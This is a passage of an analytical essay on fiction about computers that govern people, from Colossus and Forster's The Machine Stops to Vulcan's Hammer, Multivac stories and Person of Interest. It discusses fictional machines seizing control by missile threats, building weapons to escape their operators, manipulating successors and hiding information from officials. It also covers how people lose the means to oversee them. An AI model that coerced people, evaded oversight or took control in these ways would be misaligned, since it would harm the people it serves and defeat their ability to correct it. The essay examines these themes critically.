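| | Official who defers | Official under coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Would he still obey if he stopped believing that the machine knew best? | No | Yes |
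| Would he still obey if the machine could no longer hurt anyone? | Yes | No |

The earlier agreement to set up the link is harder to classify. Nobody had made a threat, but the governments attached conditions, so they were still using their own judgment. It looks most like a bargain, though the governments had forgotten that the computer already controlled the missiles.

Understanding how the machine works also matters less once coercion begins. An official who defers to a machine has a strong reason to learn how it reaches its decisions, because his trust may be misplaced, while someone threatened with a missile strike needs to know only what the machine demands and whether it can carry out the threat.

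### Forbin's staff become messengers

At first, a scientist or a politician dictates a question for Colossus, a junior types it at a keyboard, and the answer appears on a scrolling display. After the merger, the combined machine calls itself Unity and gives the instructions. On its orders, the staff install cameras and microphones throughout the grounds and in the missile silos. They also build it a speaker, so it no longer needs anyone to type.

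Forbin becomes a prisoner in his quarters, where a terminal on a turntable swivels to face him wherever he sits. Near the end, Unity has television cameras brought in to broadcast Forbin introducing it to the world. Forbin, who at first explained the computer to the president, now speaks for it when it chooses.

Unity needs these people because it can't do manual work. When the Americans hand over their missiles, it can launch them, but it can't aim them or install cameras. It has to use its ability to launch missiles to force people to do the rest. Staff who work under threat have a strong reason to cheat, so it also has to watch them. It would have much less need for cameras in their quarters if they trusted it.

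In the magazine *Strange Horizons*, Scott quotes Colossus as declaring that it was built to prevent war and has now done so. The Next Reel's podcast episode *Colossus* finds the machine frightening because it does not malfunction. The lock does not malfunction either. The Americans wanted to stop people from interfering with their defence, and the lock also stops anyone who later wants to turn the machine off.

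Sci-fi Interfaces objects that it is hard to believe neither the scientists nor the military had thought through what might go wrong at the height of the Cold War. The objection is stronger against the film, where everyone seems surprised, than against the novel, where Forbin is worried from the start. But foresight would have helped only before the computer was sealed, when it could, for example, have been fitted with a lock that several officials had to open together. Such a lock would have kept out a lone spy and still let Forbin back in.

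Nobody in the story has lost a skill. The officers who commanded the missiles a week earlier presumably still know how, and they could go back to work if they regained access. The film ends with Forbin vowing to resist forever, though he has no obvious way to do it. Jones published two sequels, in 1974 and 1977, and EBSCO's entry reports that Colossus finally remains humanity's guardian until people learn enough to guard themselves. By then, people would need to regain that knowledge as well as access.

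### A machine that everyone knows a part of

In *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), people live alone in identical underground cells, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation. A Central Committee publishes the Book of the Machine, which lists which button to press in any situation. Each cell has a door that anyone can open, but most people dread the tunnel outside. When the authorities abolish the respirators that people need on the surface, nearly everyone accepts it quietly.

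The society uses some coercion. The Committee can sentence people to Homelessness, which means putting them out on the surface to die. When a young man called Kuno climbs up without a permit, the worm-like Mending Apparatus drags him back. But his mother Vashti, a lecturer on music, obeys without being threatened. She kisses the Book at night, and she is more shocked that Kuno found his own way out than that he was in danger.

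In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", no one understands the Machine as a whole any more. Its designers left full directions, but each of their successors learned only part of them. The better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's.

When each worker understands only one part of the Machine, many faults can be left without an expert. If the Machine had only 50 parts, with one worker for each, there would be 1,225 pairs of parts (50 × 49 / 2), and no worker would be responsible for faults in how two parts worked together.

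People also no longer want to see things for themselves. A celebrated lecturer warns his audience against first-hand ideas and recommends learning about the French Revolution through a chain of ten great minds, each passing on what the one before thought. The mathematicians in "The Evitable Conflict" are also ten steps away from the work they rely on, but nobody in that story calls the distance an advantage.

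Vashti first notices trouble when she hears gasping sighs in her music. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that personal complaints can reach it only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which will forward hers in its turn. She asks whether others have complained, and the Mending Apparatus committee refuses to answer.

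That refusal may do more damage than the delay. A friend of Vashti's hears a jarring noise and can't tell whether it is in the wall or in her own head. If people in many countries knew they had all heard similar noises, they would have good evidence that the Machine itself was faulty. The committee receives the complaints and could compare them, but there is no sign that it does.

In "The Machine Stops", people gradually get used to the Machine's faults. Vashti comes to accept the sighs in her music as part of the melody, and others put up with mouldy fruit and stinking bath water. They can't get used to going without sleep, so they protest when beds fail to appear all over the world, though many blame a saboteur. The committee then admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Anyone who understood the Machine would find this the worst news so far, because it means nothing else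 will be mended either. A lecturer asks everyone to wait patiently for the apparatus to recover, and his audience applauds.

Later, as the light and air get worse, somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to study the workings of the central power station, which is in France.

Only Kuno sees the end coming. "The Machine is stopping, I know it, I know the signs," he tells his mother, who laughs. He never says what the signs are, but he has walked the Machine's tunnels and watched it make a repair from the outside, so he is better placed to notice them than someone who only presses buttons. He can't act on this, though, because he doesn't know how to mend the Machine either.

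No one in the cells recovers. The communication system fails, then the light and the air, and people die in the tunnels by the hundred. Kuno says he has spoken to others who live on the surface, hidden in the mist and the ferns, but nothing else in the story confirms this. If he is right, humanity will survive through people who already live without the Machine, so nobody will need to relearn how it worked. Vashti expects some fool to restart the Machine tomorrow, but Kuno insists that humanity has learnt its lesson.

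### Arithmetic as a secret weapon

In *The Feeling of Power* (1958), Asimov imagines people regaining a lost skill, with discouraging results. Earth is at war with Deneb, and computers direct the weapons on both sides. Hardly anyone knows that people can calculate without computers. Myron Aub, a low-grade technician, multiplies 17 by 23 on paper in front of a general and a congressman. The congressman checks the answer on his pocket computer and asks how Aub guessed it. Aub then correctly multiplies 5,738 by 7,239 to get 41,537,382.

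Nobody had noticed that the skill was missing, because the computers give correct answers throughout the story and people had never heard of the method. When the president hears about Aub, he asks how anyone can know how a computer works. Computers have long designed other computers, as in "The Evitable Conflict", and humans directly designed only the simple early ones. Aub rebuilds some of these as a hobby and has taught himself to imitate them.

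Aub recovers a procedure without the reasons for it. He knows that seven times three is twenty-one because the computer has always given that answer, and when the congressman objects that it may not always do so, Aub stammers that maybe it won't. He can't explain why he writes one figure underneath another. The officials accept his results because their computers confirm them, so they still defer to the computers. They could easily check small products themselves by laying out, for example, seven rows of three pebbles and counting them, but nobody does.

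The congressman presents the discovery to the president as "liberation from the machine", and it becomes a secret military programme called Project Number. The general wants warships without computers, which could be built in a fifth of the time and for a tenth of the money, giving Earth five or ten times as many as Deneb. He also wants manned missiles steered by hand calculation, because "a man is much more dispensable than a computer". Aub, who had hoped his method would benefit mankind, kills himself.

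The general's missiles would probably be useless. The project is based on the theory that a human mind can do what a computer does, because a computer performs a finite number of operations on a finite amount of data. This is true only if the mind has enough time. Shuman, the senior programmer who discovered Aub, needs five minutes to divide 27 by 13 to six decimal places, and a missile crew under fire would not have that long.

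Asimov is pessimistic even if the scheme works. The officials depend less on computers and use that freedom to continue the same war more cheaply. At Aub's funeral, Shuman reflects with satisfaction that he can multiply nine by seven in his head.

### When the computers stop

In *The Tale of the Big Computer*, Alfvén (1966) bases the case for machine rule mainly on speed. His narrator, a historian who admires computers and may be one, cites a "Sociological Complexity Theorem", according to which people can't organise a society that is both stable and progressive. New inventions change society before people can study it and act, so their plans come too late, like a three-day weather forecast that takes more than three days to calculate.

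Many human brains working together could, in principle, do the job fast enough, but speech and writing are too slow to co-ordinate them. This is a good reason to use computers but a weaker reason to expect them to succeed, because they also speed up the changes they have to keep up with.

The manager of a company gives up his job in small steps:

1. The computer works out the profit or loss from each course of action, and he chooses the highest figure. He has to assume that the figures are right, because the calculation is too complex for him to check.
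2. He lets the computer choose while he is on holiday, since picking the largest of three numbers requires no skill.
3. The computer follows technical and economic news for him, because there is too much of it to read.
4. The computer starts to propose the courses of action itself, which leaves him with business trips and representing the firm abroad.

The first handover matters most, although the manager still appears to be in charge at that stage. Once he can't judge the figures, he gives up little more by letting the computer compare them.

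The government loses power more suddenly. It approves a new computer to reorganise the administration, not realising from the wiring diagram that the computer will replace the government. When its members find out, they try desperately to regain control but fail because none of them can program a computer. Nobody has sealed the machine, so a government with one good programmer might have had a chance.

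Every citizen then becomes a member of parliament. The computers rank the proposals, and most people fit a device that automatically votes for Proposal No. 1. Anyone may switch it off and vote for No. 2 without penalty, but that freedom is of little use to someone who can't tell which proposal is better. Fewer people can, because compulsory schooling has ended. Learning seems unnecessary when the computers store all knowledge and supply it on request. Farming has mostly disappeared too, since factories make the food.

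One day the communication network goes silent. It has failed once or twice before, so people joke about it with their neighbours. It comes back briefly with a report of some faults, and then the power goes off all over the world. Within about two days people are hungry and thirsty.

The factories and power stations are undamaged, but no computer is sending them signals. People disconnect the automatic controls and get some factories and stations running by hand. The factories soon stop again because they need raw materials from other factories that are still idle. Then the power stations stop because the factories can't deliver spare parts. Every restart fails in a similar way, and without computers no one can survey the whole system. Most of the world's population dies within a year.

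There had been rumours of grave problems in the world organisation, but most people first realise how much they have forgotten when the collapse comes. Those who gardened, fished or hunted as a hobby have the best chance of surviving. Others plunder museums for axes and have to learn to use them. The old knowledge is still in the computers' memories, but nobody can read it without electricity, and even a computer with power yields little of value.

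Recovery is possible here, though it takes a long time. Survivors study old machines and work out their principles, much as Aub did, and the few remaining computer experts set up schools. The work goes faster than the original development because people are reconstructing things they know once existed. Eventually they get the computers working again.

They never establish why the computers stopped, but the historian reports several theories. One central computer may have sent a faulty signal that cut off its own power, leaving it unable to send a correction. The system may have reassigned the computers that controlled the power supply to help repair a small fault elsewhere. Or rival groups of administrators, having abolished everyone else's job, may have fought for control of the central computers in a battle that lasted less than a second. A related theory blames a bureaucracy that had grown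 as large as it could.

The survivors act on the unproven theories that blame people. They decide to stop humans from maintaining computers, and later from manufacturing them. This is a poor inference, because if a faulty signal or a badly reassigned computer caused the collapse, removing the administrators would not prevent another. The historian also admits that the collapse left the computers helpless and that there might have been no reconstruction without people, whose role the survivors are now eliminating.

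By the end of the book, people have forgotten how to maintain computers. They also can no longer seize control of them, because all production would automatically stop if people rebelled. Supercomputers are calculating how many human beings to keep, and the historian looks forward to the result with complete confidence.

### Finding out in time

The government in *Colossus* locks itself out of the machine on a particular date. The night before the president's announcement, anyone in the government could have asked Forbin who would be able to turn the machine off. He could have answered correctly, and they would have needed no special knowledge to understand him.

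"The Machine Stops" has no comparable date. At some point the last person who understood the whole Machine died, but the Machine kept running, so nobody had a reason to record the day. A worker who learned only his own duties was doing his job well. If asked whether the Machine was properly maintained, every committee could truthfully have answered that each part had trained staff.

People who have locked themselves out find out the first time they try to get back in, but people who have lost a skill usually don't notice until the machine fails and they need the skill most. Aub's arithmetic is an exception, but it depended on one man's hobby.

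An institution could find out earlier whether it can still manage without the machine by turning it off for a day. To be useful, the drill has to make people do the machine's work by hand. None of these societies tries it. The brief network failures in Alfvén's book might have served as a warning, but someone repaired them each time, so people learned only to expect repairs.

Drills also become more dangerous as dependence grows. When a company first lets a computer choose between three profit figures, a day without it does almost no harm, and hardly anyone would see the point of a drill. By the time Vashti's city needs a drill, a day without the Machine would kill nearly everybody in it.

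## Officials who stand between the machine and everyone else

In "The Machine Stops", Vashti could complain about the Machine only to the committee that repaired it, which decided what to do with her complaint. Such officials are intermediaries, because all questions to the machine, or all answers from it, must pass through them. In other stories, intermediaries alter the questions, rewrite the answers or follow a policy of their own, and the public attributes the results to the machine.

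Most governing machines in fiction need officials to stand between them and the public. In Asimov's *All the Troubles of the World*, one army of civil servants feeds data to the giant computer Multivac and another interprets its answers.

Controlling the machine's answers usually gives an official more power than controlling its data. To steer the machine through its data, he has to guess what it will do with them, which is hard when nobody understands how it works. If he controls the answers, he can read each one and change any he doesn't like. The machine's opacity also protects him, because nobody else can tell that it wouldn't have given the altered answer.

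### Three men and a coin

Asimov used Multivac again in "The Machine That Won the War", which *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* published in October 1961. Earth has just defeated Deneb, and the public credits Multivac with the victory. Three men who worked with it are resting in its underground chambers. John Henderson was its chief programmer, Max Jablonsky was its chief interpreter, and Lamar Swift, the executive director of the Solar Federation, made the decisions.

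Henderson is the first to confess, telling the others that Multivac had nothing to do with the victory, because the data he received were worthless. People could not be trusted to report accurately in wartime because they were protecting themselves. According to Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War* (2021), he adjusted the figures by intuition "until they looked right".

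Jablonsky then admits that Multivac wasn't working properly anyway, since the war had left it short of staff and spare parts. He had used his own intuition to correct its results. Swift is surprised, but he had suspected the reports were unreliable. He had ignored them and flipped a coin whenever he had a particularly hard decision to make.

The chain has three links, with Multivac between the first and the second:

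1. Henderson decides what Multivac is told.
2. Jablonsky decides what Swift is told that Multivac answered.
3. Swift decides what the fleet does.

Each man could cancel the work done before him. Henderson's guesses reached Swift only if Multivac processed them correctly and Jablonsky left the result alone. Jablonsky's guesses mattered only if Swift read and believed them.

A small calculation makes this more exact. Suppose that Swift has to choose between two plans, one of which is right. Let q be the chance that Multivac picks the right one, given the data that Henderson fed it. Jablonsky passes on a share k of its answers unchanged and replaces the rest with his own guesses, which are right with probability j. Swift follows a share f of the reports and tosses a coin for the rest. If nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong, Swift's chance of choosing correctly is

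f × [k × q + (1 − k) × j] + (1 − f) × ½

The machine's quality, q, matters only after it is multiplied by both k and f. In the table, Jablonsky's guesses are right 60 per cent of the time.

| Multivac picks the right plan | Both men follow Multivac | Jablonsky replaces half the answers, Swift follows him | Swift always tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 67.5% | 50% |
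| 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% |

In the last column, a perfect computer and a useless one lead to the same result. Swift's hard decisions would therefore have been just as good if Multivac had never worked. He mentions the coin only for hard decisions, so he may have read the reports on easier ones. But those reports were what he calls a "manmade interpretation of manmade data", so Multivac can't have contributed much to the easier decisions either.

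The public judges Multivac by Earth's victory, which is weak evidence because one side was going to win whether or not the computer worked. If victory had required ten coin tosses to all come out right, Earth's chance of winning would have been 1 in 1,024. Presumably Earth could make some mistakes and still win, or the decisions mattered less than the three men thought.

Swift's coin also has an advantage that nobody in the story mentions. Suppose he can attack through either of two equally good mountain passes, and the enemy can defend only one. An enemy who has learned how Swift or Multivac chooses will often defend the right pass, but nobody can predict a fair coin, so the enemy will guess wrong half the time. Game theory, which Dubarle had in mind when he compared government to a game, recommends a random choice in this kind of contest, but not when one plan is better and Swift could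 learn which from a good report.

### Why nobody told Swift

Henderson could have reported during the war that his data were bad. He didn't because, as Tearle (2023) explains in *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'The Machine That Won the War'*, the whole war effort centred on Multivac, and anyone who spoke against it would have been replaced. Jablonsky kept quiet about the machine's faults for the same reason.

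Their silence hid the problem from everyone further along the chain. Henderson's figures looked plausible when they reached Multivac, as did Jablonsky's results when they reached Swift. If the two men had been less conscientious, they would have passed on obvious nonsense, and someone would have had to investigate. Because they tried to repair the damage, Earth went on using scarce labour and parts for a computer that its commander ignored.

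Literariness reads the story as showing that arrogance, self-centredness and a taste for risk are part of all human action, with or without machines. That reading is hard on Henderson and Jablonsky, who were right that something was wrong and had reason to think that an honest report would only get them replaced by someone more obedient. The fault lay with a government that had staked so much on Multivac that it would dismiss anyone who criticised the machine.

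Tearle also thinks that the last confession spoils any simple moral about human intuition and machines. The first two men trusted their instincts over the computer, which suggests that people are wiser, but the third, Swift, trusted neither. Tearle sees the coin and the computer as similar because both let Swift avoid personal responsibility. Swift half admits this in the closing passage, which Freedman (2024) reprints in *Dystopian Visions*, when he says that Multivac is not the computer that can most efficiently "lift the load of decision from the shoulders of the executive".

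Swift settles questions by tossing a coin because he doesn't believe Multivac, but he can't tell the families of dead soldiers that the coin came up tails. He still needs Multivac as a respectable source for his orders, and the arrangement works only while people think that the computer chose.

Officials can trust their own judgment over a computer's without doing anything wrong. Freedman, who writes about computing in schools, says he leaves room for user input in his spreadsheets because common sense should sometimes prevail. Anyone who opens such a spreadsheet can see where the user typed in a number. Henderson and Jablonsky left no such record, so if the war had gone badly, an inquiry would have studied the computer and missed the three people who made the choices. The Japanese series *Psycho-Pass* goes further by hiding a human element inside the machine.

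### The rebels that Vulcan 3 never heard about

Henderson, Jablonsky and Swift each controlled one step of the process, but a single official controls every step in Philip K. Dick's novel *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960), which he expanded from a 1956 magazine story.

The novel is set in 2029, according to Fantasy Literature's *Vulcan's Hammer by Philip K. Dick*. An atomic war ended in 1992, and a year later seventy nations agreed that people could not be trusted to run their own affairs. They handed policy to a computer because it would decide without emotion. The computer is now in its third version, Vulcan 3, and a Geneva organisation called Unity (no relation to the merged computer in *Colossus*) carries out its instructions. Vulcan 3 is in a hidden underground fortress, where staff feed it information and questions on punched cards.

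Only Jason Dill, the head of Unity, may consult Vulcan 3. His regional directors, including William Barris in North America, receive its policy through him. Neither they nor anyone else can distinguish Vulcan 3's orders from ones Dill made up.

Dill keeps all information about the Healers out of Vulcan 3's data. The Healers are a mass movement that wants to destroy the computer and return government to human beings, and they are the most serious political threat Unity faces.

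He does this on advice from Vulcan 2, the older computer that Vulcan 3 replaced, which he still visits. So the most powerful man in the world is deferring to a machine even when he deceives Vulcan 3, the one act in which he looks independent.

Facts left out of the computer's data leave traces, because other facts are connected to them. Omission still seems safer than invention. Mackenzie, in "The Evitable Conflict", relied on the Machine to reject any figure that didn't fit the others, and an omission gives it no figure to reject. But suppose about 40 Unity officials normally die in a year, and Healers kill another 50. Dill can remove the reports of the murders, but Vulcan 3 will still receive about 90 requests for replacements. If he removes 50 of the requests, the payroll will list 50 new people whom nobody asked for. If he corrects the payroll, the pension fund will be paying 50 widows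 too many. He has to keep finding and altering records that bear on the movement, because the computer could discover it from a single record he missed.

Vulcan 3 works out from the data it still receives that something is missing, and it begins to question Dill. It can also work out that he is responsible, because the monopoly that protects his secret from other people also means that everything sent to the machine passes through him. If a hundred clerks sent it reports independently, a gap might be an accident or the work of any of them.

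Vulcan 3 then stops relying on him. It builds its own flying weapons, the hammers of the title, to find out what is happening outside its fortress and to attack its enemies, including Vulcan 2.

### What secrecy does to both of them

Before this, people's one practical control over Vulcan 3 was that it knew only what they told it. Dill secretly withheld information about the matter that most concerned its survival, against the machine's wishes, and so gave it a reason to find a way round him. In Jones's novel, Colossus got its cameras by threatening people with missiles, so they at least knew the cameras were there. Vulcan 3 got its own senses without asking, and for a while Unity's directors blamed the Healers for the attacks.

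Secrecy also makes Dill more dangerous, whatever his intentions. Since nobody can check what Vulcan 3 told him, nobody can correct him if he misunderstands it, or stop him if he starts giving orders in its name. His colleagues don't know about the missing data, so they assume that the computer has taken a worldwide rebellion into account and carry out policies that ignore the rebellion. When something goes wrong, they have to guess who is lying. Fantasy Literature notes that all the main characters' motives remain partly suspect, and that any Unity official might be a spy for the Healers.

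As Dill tells the machine less, it searches harder for other sources. He grows more afraid to inform it, or to admit to Barris what he has done, as its behavior becomes stranger.

Dill's decision to keep news of the Healers from Vulcan 3 can be defended. A machine that values the world's stability or its own safety above everything might respond to the news by ordering Unity to kill them all, and Unity would probably obey. If Dill expected this, he had a good reason to withhold the news, but not to hide what he was doing from the other directors. If he had told them, they could have watched for unexpected behaviour from Vulcan 3, discussed what to do if it found out, and perhaps asked themselves why they were obeying a computer that they couldn't trust with the news.

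Near the end, Father Fields, who leads the Healers, tells Barris that Vulcan 2 devised the movement, having foreseen that its successor would displace it. Vulcan 2 had advised Dill to hide the rebellion from that successor without telling him who had started it. Dill thought he was controlling what the newer computer knew, while Vulcan 2 was controlling the information he acted on. An intermediary who consults a second adviser about how to handle the first is safer only if he can check what the second tells him.

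Lawrence Sutin, Dick's biographer, ranks the book among Dick's two worst science fiction novels, and Fantasy Literature complains that its descriptions of Vulcan 3 and the bunker are vague. The vagueness hurts the novel less than it might, because the story follows two bureaucrats, Barris and Dill, and almost everyone in it has to form an opinion of a computer they have never seen.

### The Lawgivers of Landru

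Dill knows what Unity is for, and he could tell anyone about the atomic war and why seventy nations wanted a ruler without emotions. In "The Return of the Archons", an episode of *Star Trek* first broadcast in February 1967, the founder has been dead for six thousand years, and his officials behave like priests. They wear hooded robes, carry staffs and speak for an authority others may not question.

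Captain Kirk and his crew visit the planet Beta III to find out what happened to the starship *Archon*, which disappeared there a century earlier. The people are calm and smiling, and they wish one another peace. They call their society the Body and obey Landru, who appears to them as a projected image of a kindly man. Officials called Lawgivers take anyone who does not fit in to a chamber for "absorption", which takes away independence of mind. They also kill an old man for mocking them.

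Landru was once a real leader. When his world was destroying itself in war, he built a computer to keep the peace after his death. The computer now uses his face and name. It has one instruction, to protect the good of the Body, and it takes this to mean an absence of conflict and change.

When the Lawgivers tell Kirk that he is to be absorbed, he refuses, and they stand still, apparently waiting for guidance. They have no procedure for a refusal. The landing party soon discovers that a staff captured from these terrifying officials is a hollow tube with no mechanism inside. Its power comes from somewhere else, as do the Lawgivers' instructions.

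An official who knows why a rule exists can often deal with a case it doesn't cover. If a guard with orders to let nobody into a laboratory knows that the reason is an infection, he will let the fire brigade into the corridor outside the sealed room but not into the room itself. A guard who knows only the order must either block the firemen or abandon the order. The Lawgivers are in the second guard's position, with an order six thousand years old.

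The Lawgivers also can't see when the rule has stopped serving its purpose. At six o'clock on a certain evening, the calm citizens begin a night of rioting, arson and assault called the Festival. In the morning they go back to wishing one another peace. A Lawgiver who remembered that Landru wanted to end violence might ask why Landru's computer permits a riot. Nobody in the episode explains the Festival, and the people who take part don't seem to need an explanation.

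The absorbed can no longer judge anything for themselves, and the computer can direct them without speaking, so most of this obedience isn't deference. When the Lawgivers fail, the computer sends a crowd of ordinary citizens to attack Kirk's party with clubs and stones. Because it controls their minds, the episode leaves out the more interesting question of why people might choose to obey.

The exception is Marplon, who works in the absorption chamber and secretly belongs to a resistance group. He only pretends to process Kirk and his first officer, Spock. They walk out smiling and talking of peace, which works because a blank smile is easy to imitate and nobody examines the people who leave. Marplon has the same kind of power as Jablonsky. The computer can give orders to half the planet, but when an official reports that he has carried one out, it has no independent way to check.

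Kirk finally talks to the computer directly and persuades it that it has been harming the Body, and it destroys itself. He leaves some of his crew behind to help the inhabitants, who now have to govern themselves without any practice.

### Paranoia, a game in which everyone is a traitor

*Paranoia* is a role-playing game by Greg Costikyan, Dan Gelber and Eric Goldberg, published in 1984 by the American company West End Games. Each player speaks and decides for one character, and a gamemaster describes what happens and plays everyone else. The gamemaster also plays the Computer, which runs an enclosed future city called Alpha Complex and insists that it is everybody's friend.

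The players' characters are Troubleshooters, whose job is to find trouble and shoot it, which in practice mostly means shooting traitors. The Computer is terrified of mutants, secret societies and Communists. It learned to fear Communists from records of the Cold War, which ended long before anybody in Alpha Complex was born, and no citizen could say what a Communist wanted or whether any are left.

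Doubting the Computer, being an unregistered mutant and joining a secret society are all treason, which is usually punished by death. The game makes nearly every Troubleshooter guilty of the last two by giving characters a hidden mutation and a secret society membership at the start. Each character also has a supply of clones to replace him when he dies. Players can also get their characters in trouble by showing too much knowledge of the game's rules, which are above the characters' security clearance.

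The clearances go by colour and apply to corridors as well as documents. If a Troubleshooter with red clearance has a mission on the far side of an orange corridor, walking along the corridor is treason, and so is failing to complete the mission. Asking the Computer what to do may also be treason, because it suggests that the orders were imperfect.

In *Paranoia*, when a team of six fails a mission and the Computer asks who the traitor was, every accusation is correct because all six are guilty. If only one were guilty, a random accusation would be right one time in six, and an official who was right much more often than that would clearly know something. With all six guilty, the Computer could execute people for years without a wrongful conviction and learn nothing about who caused the failure. Who dies depends on which of the six speaks first and which has the better story.

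Power in Alpha Complex lies with whoever can report to the Computer. It has cameras, but it depends on people to tell it what they were doing and why, and all of them have something to hide. Dill lied to Vulcan 3 about one movement, whereas the Troubleshooters lie to the Computer about nearly everything. Each lie it discovers makes it more convinced that it is surrounded by traitors, so they have to lie more. The High Programmers, at the top, can alter the Computer's programming and compete to make it serve their own plans. Ordinary citizens can't tell whether a lunatic order comes from the Computer's old fears or from somebody's recent change to its programming.

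The game's players see how this works from the inside, which is hard to arrange in a novel. Nobody at the table believes that the Computer is wise, and usually nobody wants to serve it. They praise it loudly and denounce their friends to keep their characters alive. An observer who counted declarations of loyalty would therefore think Alpha Complex far more obedient than it is.

Beta III and Alpha Complex have both kept their rules but forgotten the reasons for them. On Beta III, Landru's officials can only keep following the rules, because they have no private purposes left. In Alpha Complex, the Computer's officials have plenty, and each of them uses the rules against other people. This kind of abuse seems much more likely wherever people can still think for themselves. When nobody knows what a rule is for, an honest official can't argue that a particular use of it is wrong, so argument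 does little to deter an official who wants to misuse it.

### "Blessed by the algorithm"

Real people also talk about computer systems in religious terms, even though no Lawgivers force them to. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and artificial intelligence, examined one example in "Blessed by the Algorithm", a 2020 article in the journal *AI & Society*.

She read a set of Twitter posts to find out what the writers meant by "blessed by the algorithm", drawing on her earlier fieldwork among people who connect AI with religion. Some of the writers liked what a social media site had shown them. Others had suddenly found a large audience for their videos or other content, or had been offered good jobs through an app for casual work. One had a whole row of seats to themselves on a long flight.

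Singler argues that such posts reflect a way of thinking about AI that is religious in form, even when the writer professes no religion. The algorithm is unseen, and it brings people good or bad fortune for reasons they can't find out. She treats this as evidence against the theory that religious thinking fades as technology advances. She also discusses new religious movements that have formed around AI.

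The posts are good evidence that people talk this way and that strangers understand it, but much weaker evidence of what anyone believes. Singler chose them because they contained the phrase, so they can't show how common the attitude is among people who use the same services and never write about them. "Blessed" is also an ordinary word for lucky, and it is rarely clear from a short post whether the writer is joking. Feeling blessed is also different from deferring to the algorithm, since a driver who thanks it for a well-paid job may still turn down the next one.

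The posts do resemble the public's gratitude to Multivac. Companies employ people to decide what their systems should reward, and those people can change their minds. A video maker whose audience doubles overnight may owe it to a decision made in a meeting, but she can't know the meeting took place, so she thanks the algorithm. The passenger may have had an empty row simply because few people wanted to fly that day, not because of any algorithm.

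## Verdicts given without reasons

In three works, officials have to watch, arrest or kill people based on very little information from a machine. In Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World", they get a name and a probability. In the television series *Person of Interest*, they get an identity number, and in *Psycho-Pass*, they get a gun that unlocks when it reads a high enough score.

### A name and a probability

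Asimov published "All the Troubles of the World" in *Super-Science Fiction* in April 1958. In the story, the computer Multivac holds facts about each of four billion people. People fill in forms about their innermost thoughts and most secret deeds when they turn eighteen, and update their records every year after that. Until then, their parents answer for them, and their data go into the parent's file. The official in charge of the Baltimore ceremony warns the eighteen-year-olds not to lie, because a false answer won't fit the pattern of the others.

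Every morning Multivac lists the crimes that people may commit in the coming day, with a probability for each. Bernard Gulliman, who chairs the Central Board of Corrections, gets a copy six inches thick that no human could read. District offices get the entries for their own areas and put the likely criminals and victims under observation. The law lets officers arrest only someone who has done something. Sometimes a warning is enough to prevent the crime. One character remembers a bank employee who was thinking of stealing fifty thousand dollars and left the money alone after officials telephoned and told him to.

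Gulliman hopes to be the first chairman to finish a one-year term without a murder anywhere on Earth. There were eight during his predecessor's term. One morning's list names two possible murderers, neither with a probability above 15 per cent. If the two cases were unconnected, there was at least a 72 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.85) that neither would have killed anyone. Observation does fairly little harm, so a 15 per cent probability may be enough to justify it. But if no murder follows, nobody can tell whether the officers stopped a killer or followed a harmless man, and the public credits Multivac either way.

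The co-ordinator, Ali Othman, and his assistant, Rafe Leemy, keep one crime off Gulliman's copy. According to Multivac, there is a 12.3 per cent chance that a Baltimore man called Joseph Manners will destroy it. They expect an elected politician to panic and get in the way, so they deal with Manners themselves, checking the probability as they go:

| What the officials have done so far | Probability |
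|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.3% |
| Watched Manners, then put him under house arrest | 17.3% |
| Arrested him | 22.4% |
| Ordered a search for his younger son | 19.6% |
| Found out where the son was going | Under 4% |

Manners can't defend himself, because nobody will tell him what crime he is supposed to be planning. His elder son says Multivac doesn't make mistakes and suggests that the plan may be subconscious. The officer who takes him away says he is "not at liberty" to give a reason, and ignores Manners's objection that the arrest is illegal. An examination called Psychic Probing finds no sign of a crime.

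Othman later realises that Multivac meant the younger son, Ben, who is sixteen and too young to have a file of his own. Othman had always known this rule, so his mistake did not come from the machine's complexity. If Multivac had added one line about what the suspect was going to do, he could have seen that a man in custody could not do it.

The two officials could have asked Multivac for that explanation. Anyone can type a question at a Multivac station and get an answer within minutes, but neither of them thinks to do it. Ben does ask a question. He wants to know how to help his father, and a card directs him to take the expressway to Washington, tell the guards that he has a message for a Dr. Trumbull, and eventually push a small lever down when a light turns red. He can't see what this has to do with his father, but he has complete faith in Multivac and leaves at a run. Two men seize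 him at the controls. Pushing the lever would have burned out enough circuits to require a month of repairs, and Gulliman believes that even a short interruption would have brought down the government and the economy.

Multivac planned all of this. It picked the Manners family because Ben looks exactly like one of Trumbull's pages, so the guards would let him through. Ben asked his question only because officials had arrested his father, whom Multivac had reported.

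This makes it hard to say what the 12.3 per cent measured. The probabilities for the two possible murderers fall when officers start to watch them, which suggests that Multivac's figures normally give the chance of a crime if officials do nothing more. But if officials had done nothing about Manners, Ben would have stayed at home and the chance should have been close to zero, unless Multivac had another scheme ready. The figure for Manners must therefore have allowed for what officials were likely to do. Othman treats it like any other figure and intervenes, although in this case doing so creates the danger.

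Othman gets a warning, because the probability goes up each time he acts. Even an official who couldn't follow any of Multivac's reasoning could conclude from this that he was doing something wrong. Othman notices the rise and admits he can't explain it, but decides to "get a bit more drastic" before telling Gulliman.

Officials can ask Multivac why without being punished. At the end of the story, Othman uses the terminal on Gulliman's desk to ask Multivac what it wants more than anything else, and it replies, "I want to die." He thinks fifty years of humanity's secrets and troubles have worn it out, and he expects it to succeed in dying eventually. This time it could not avoid reporting the rising probability or keeping a record of its answer to Ben, but he thinks it will learn to hide such things, and officials would then lose the only two clues that helped them.

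### A number from "Research"

*Person of Interest* ran on the American network CBS from 2011 to 2016. Its computer, called the Machine, follows people through telephone networks, GPS satellites and surveillance cameras, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society*. Harold Finch built it for the government to detect terrorism. It outputs a Social Security number, the nine-digit number that identifies an American to the state.

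According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling devices, Finch encrypted the Machine's operating system and gave the government no plans or documentation, so that officials could not adapt the technology for other purposes. They can only feed the Machine data and wait for numbers. This protects everyone's privacy, because an official who could question a computer that reads every message might be tempted to ask about a political opponent or a former wife.

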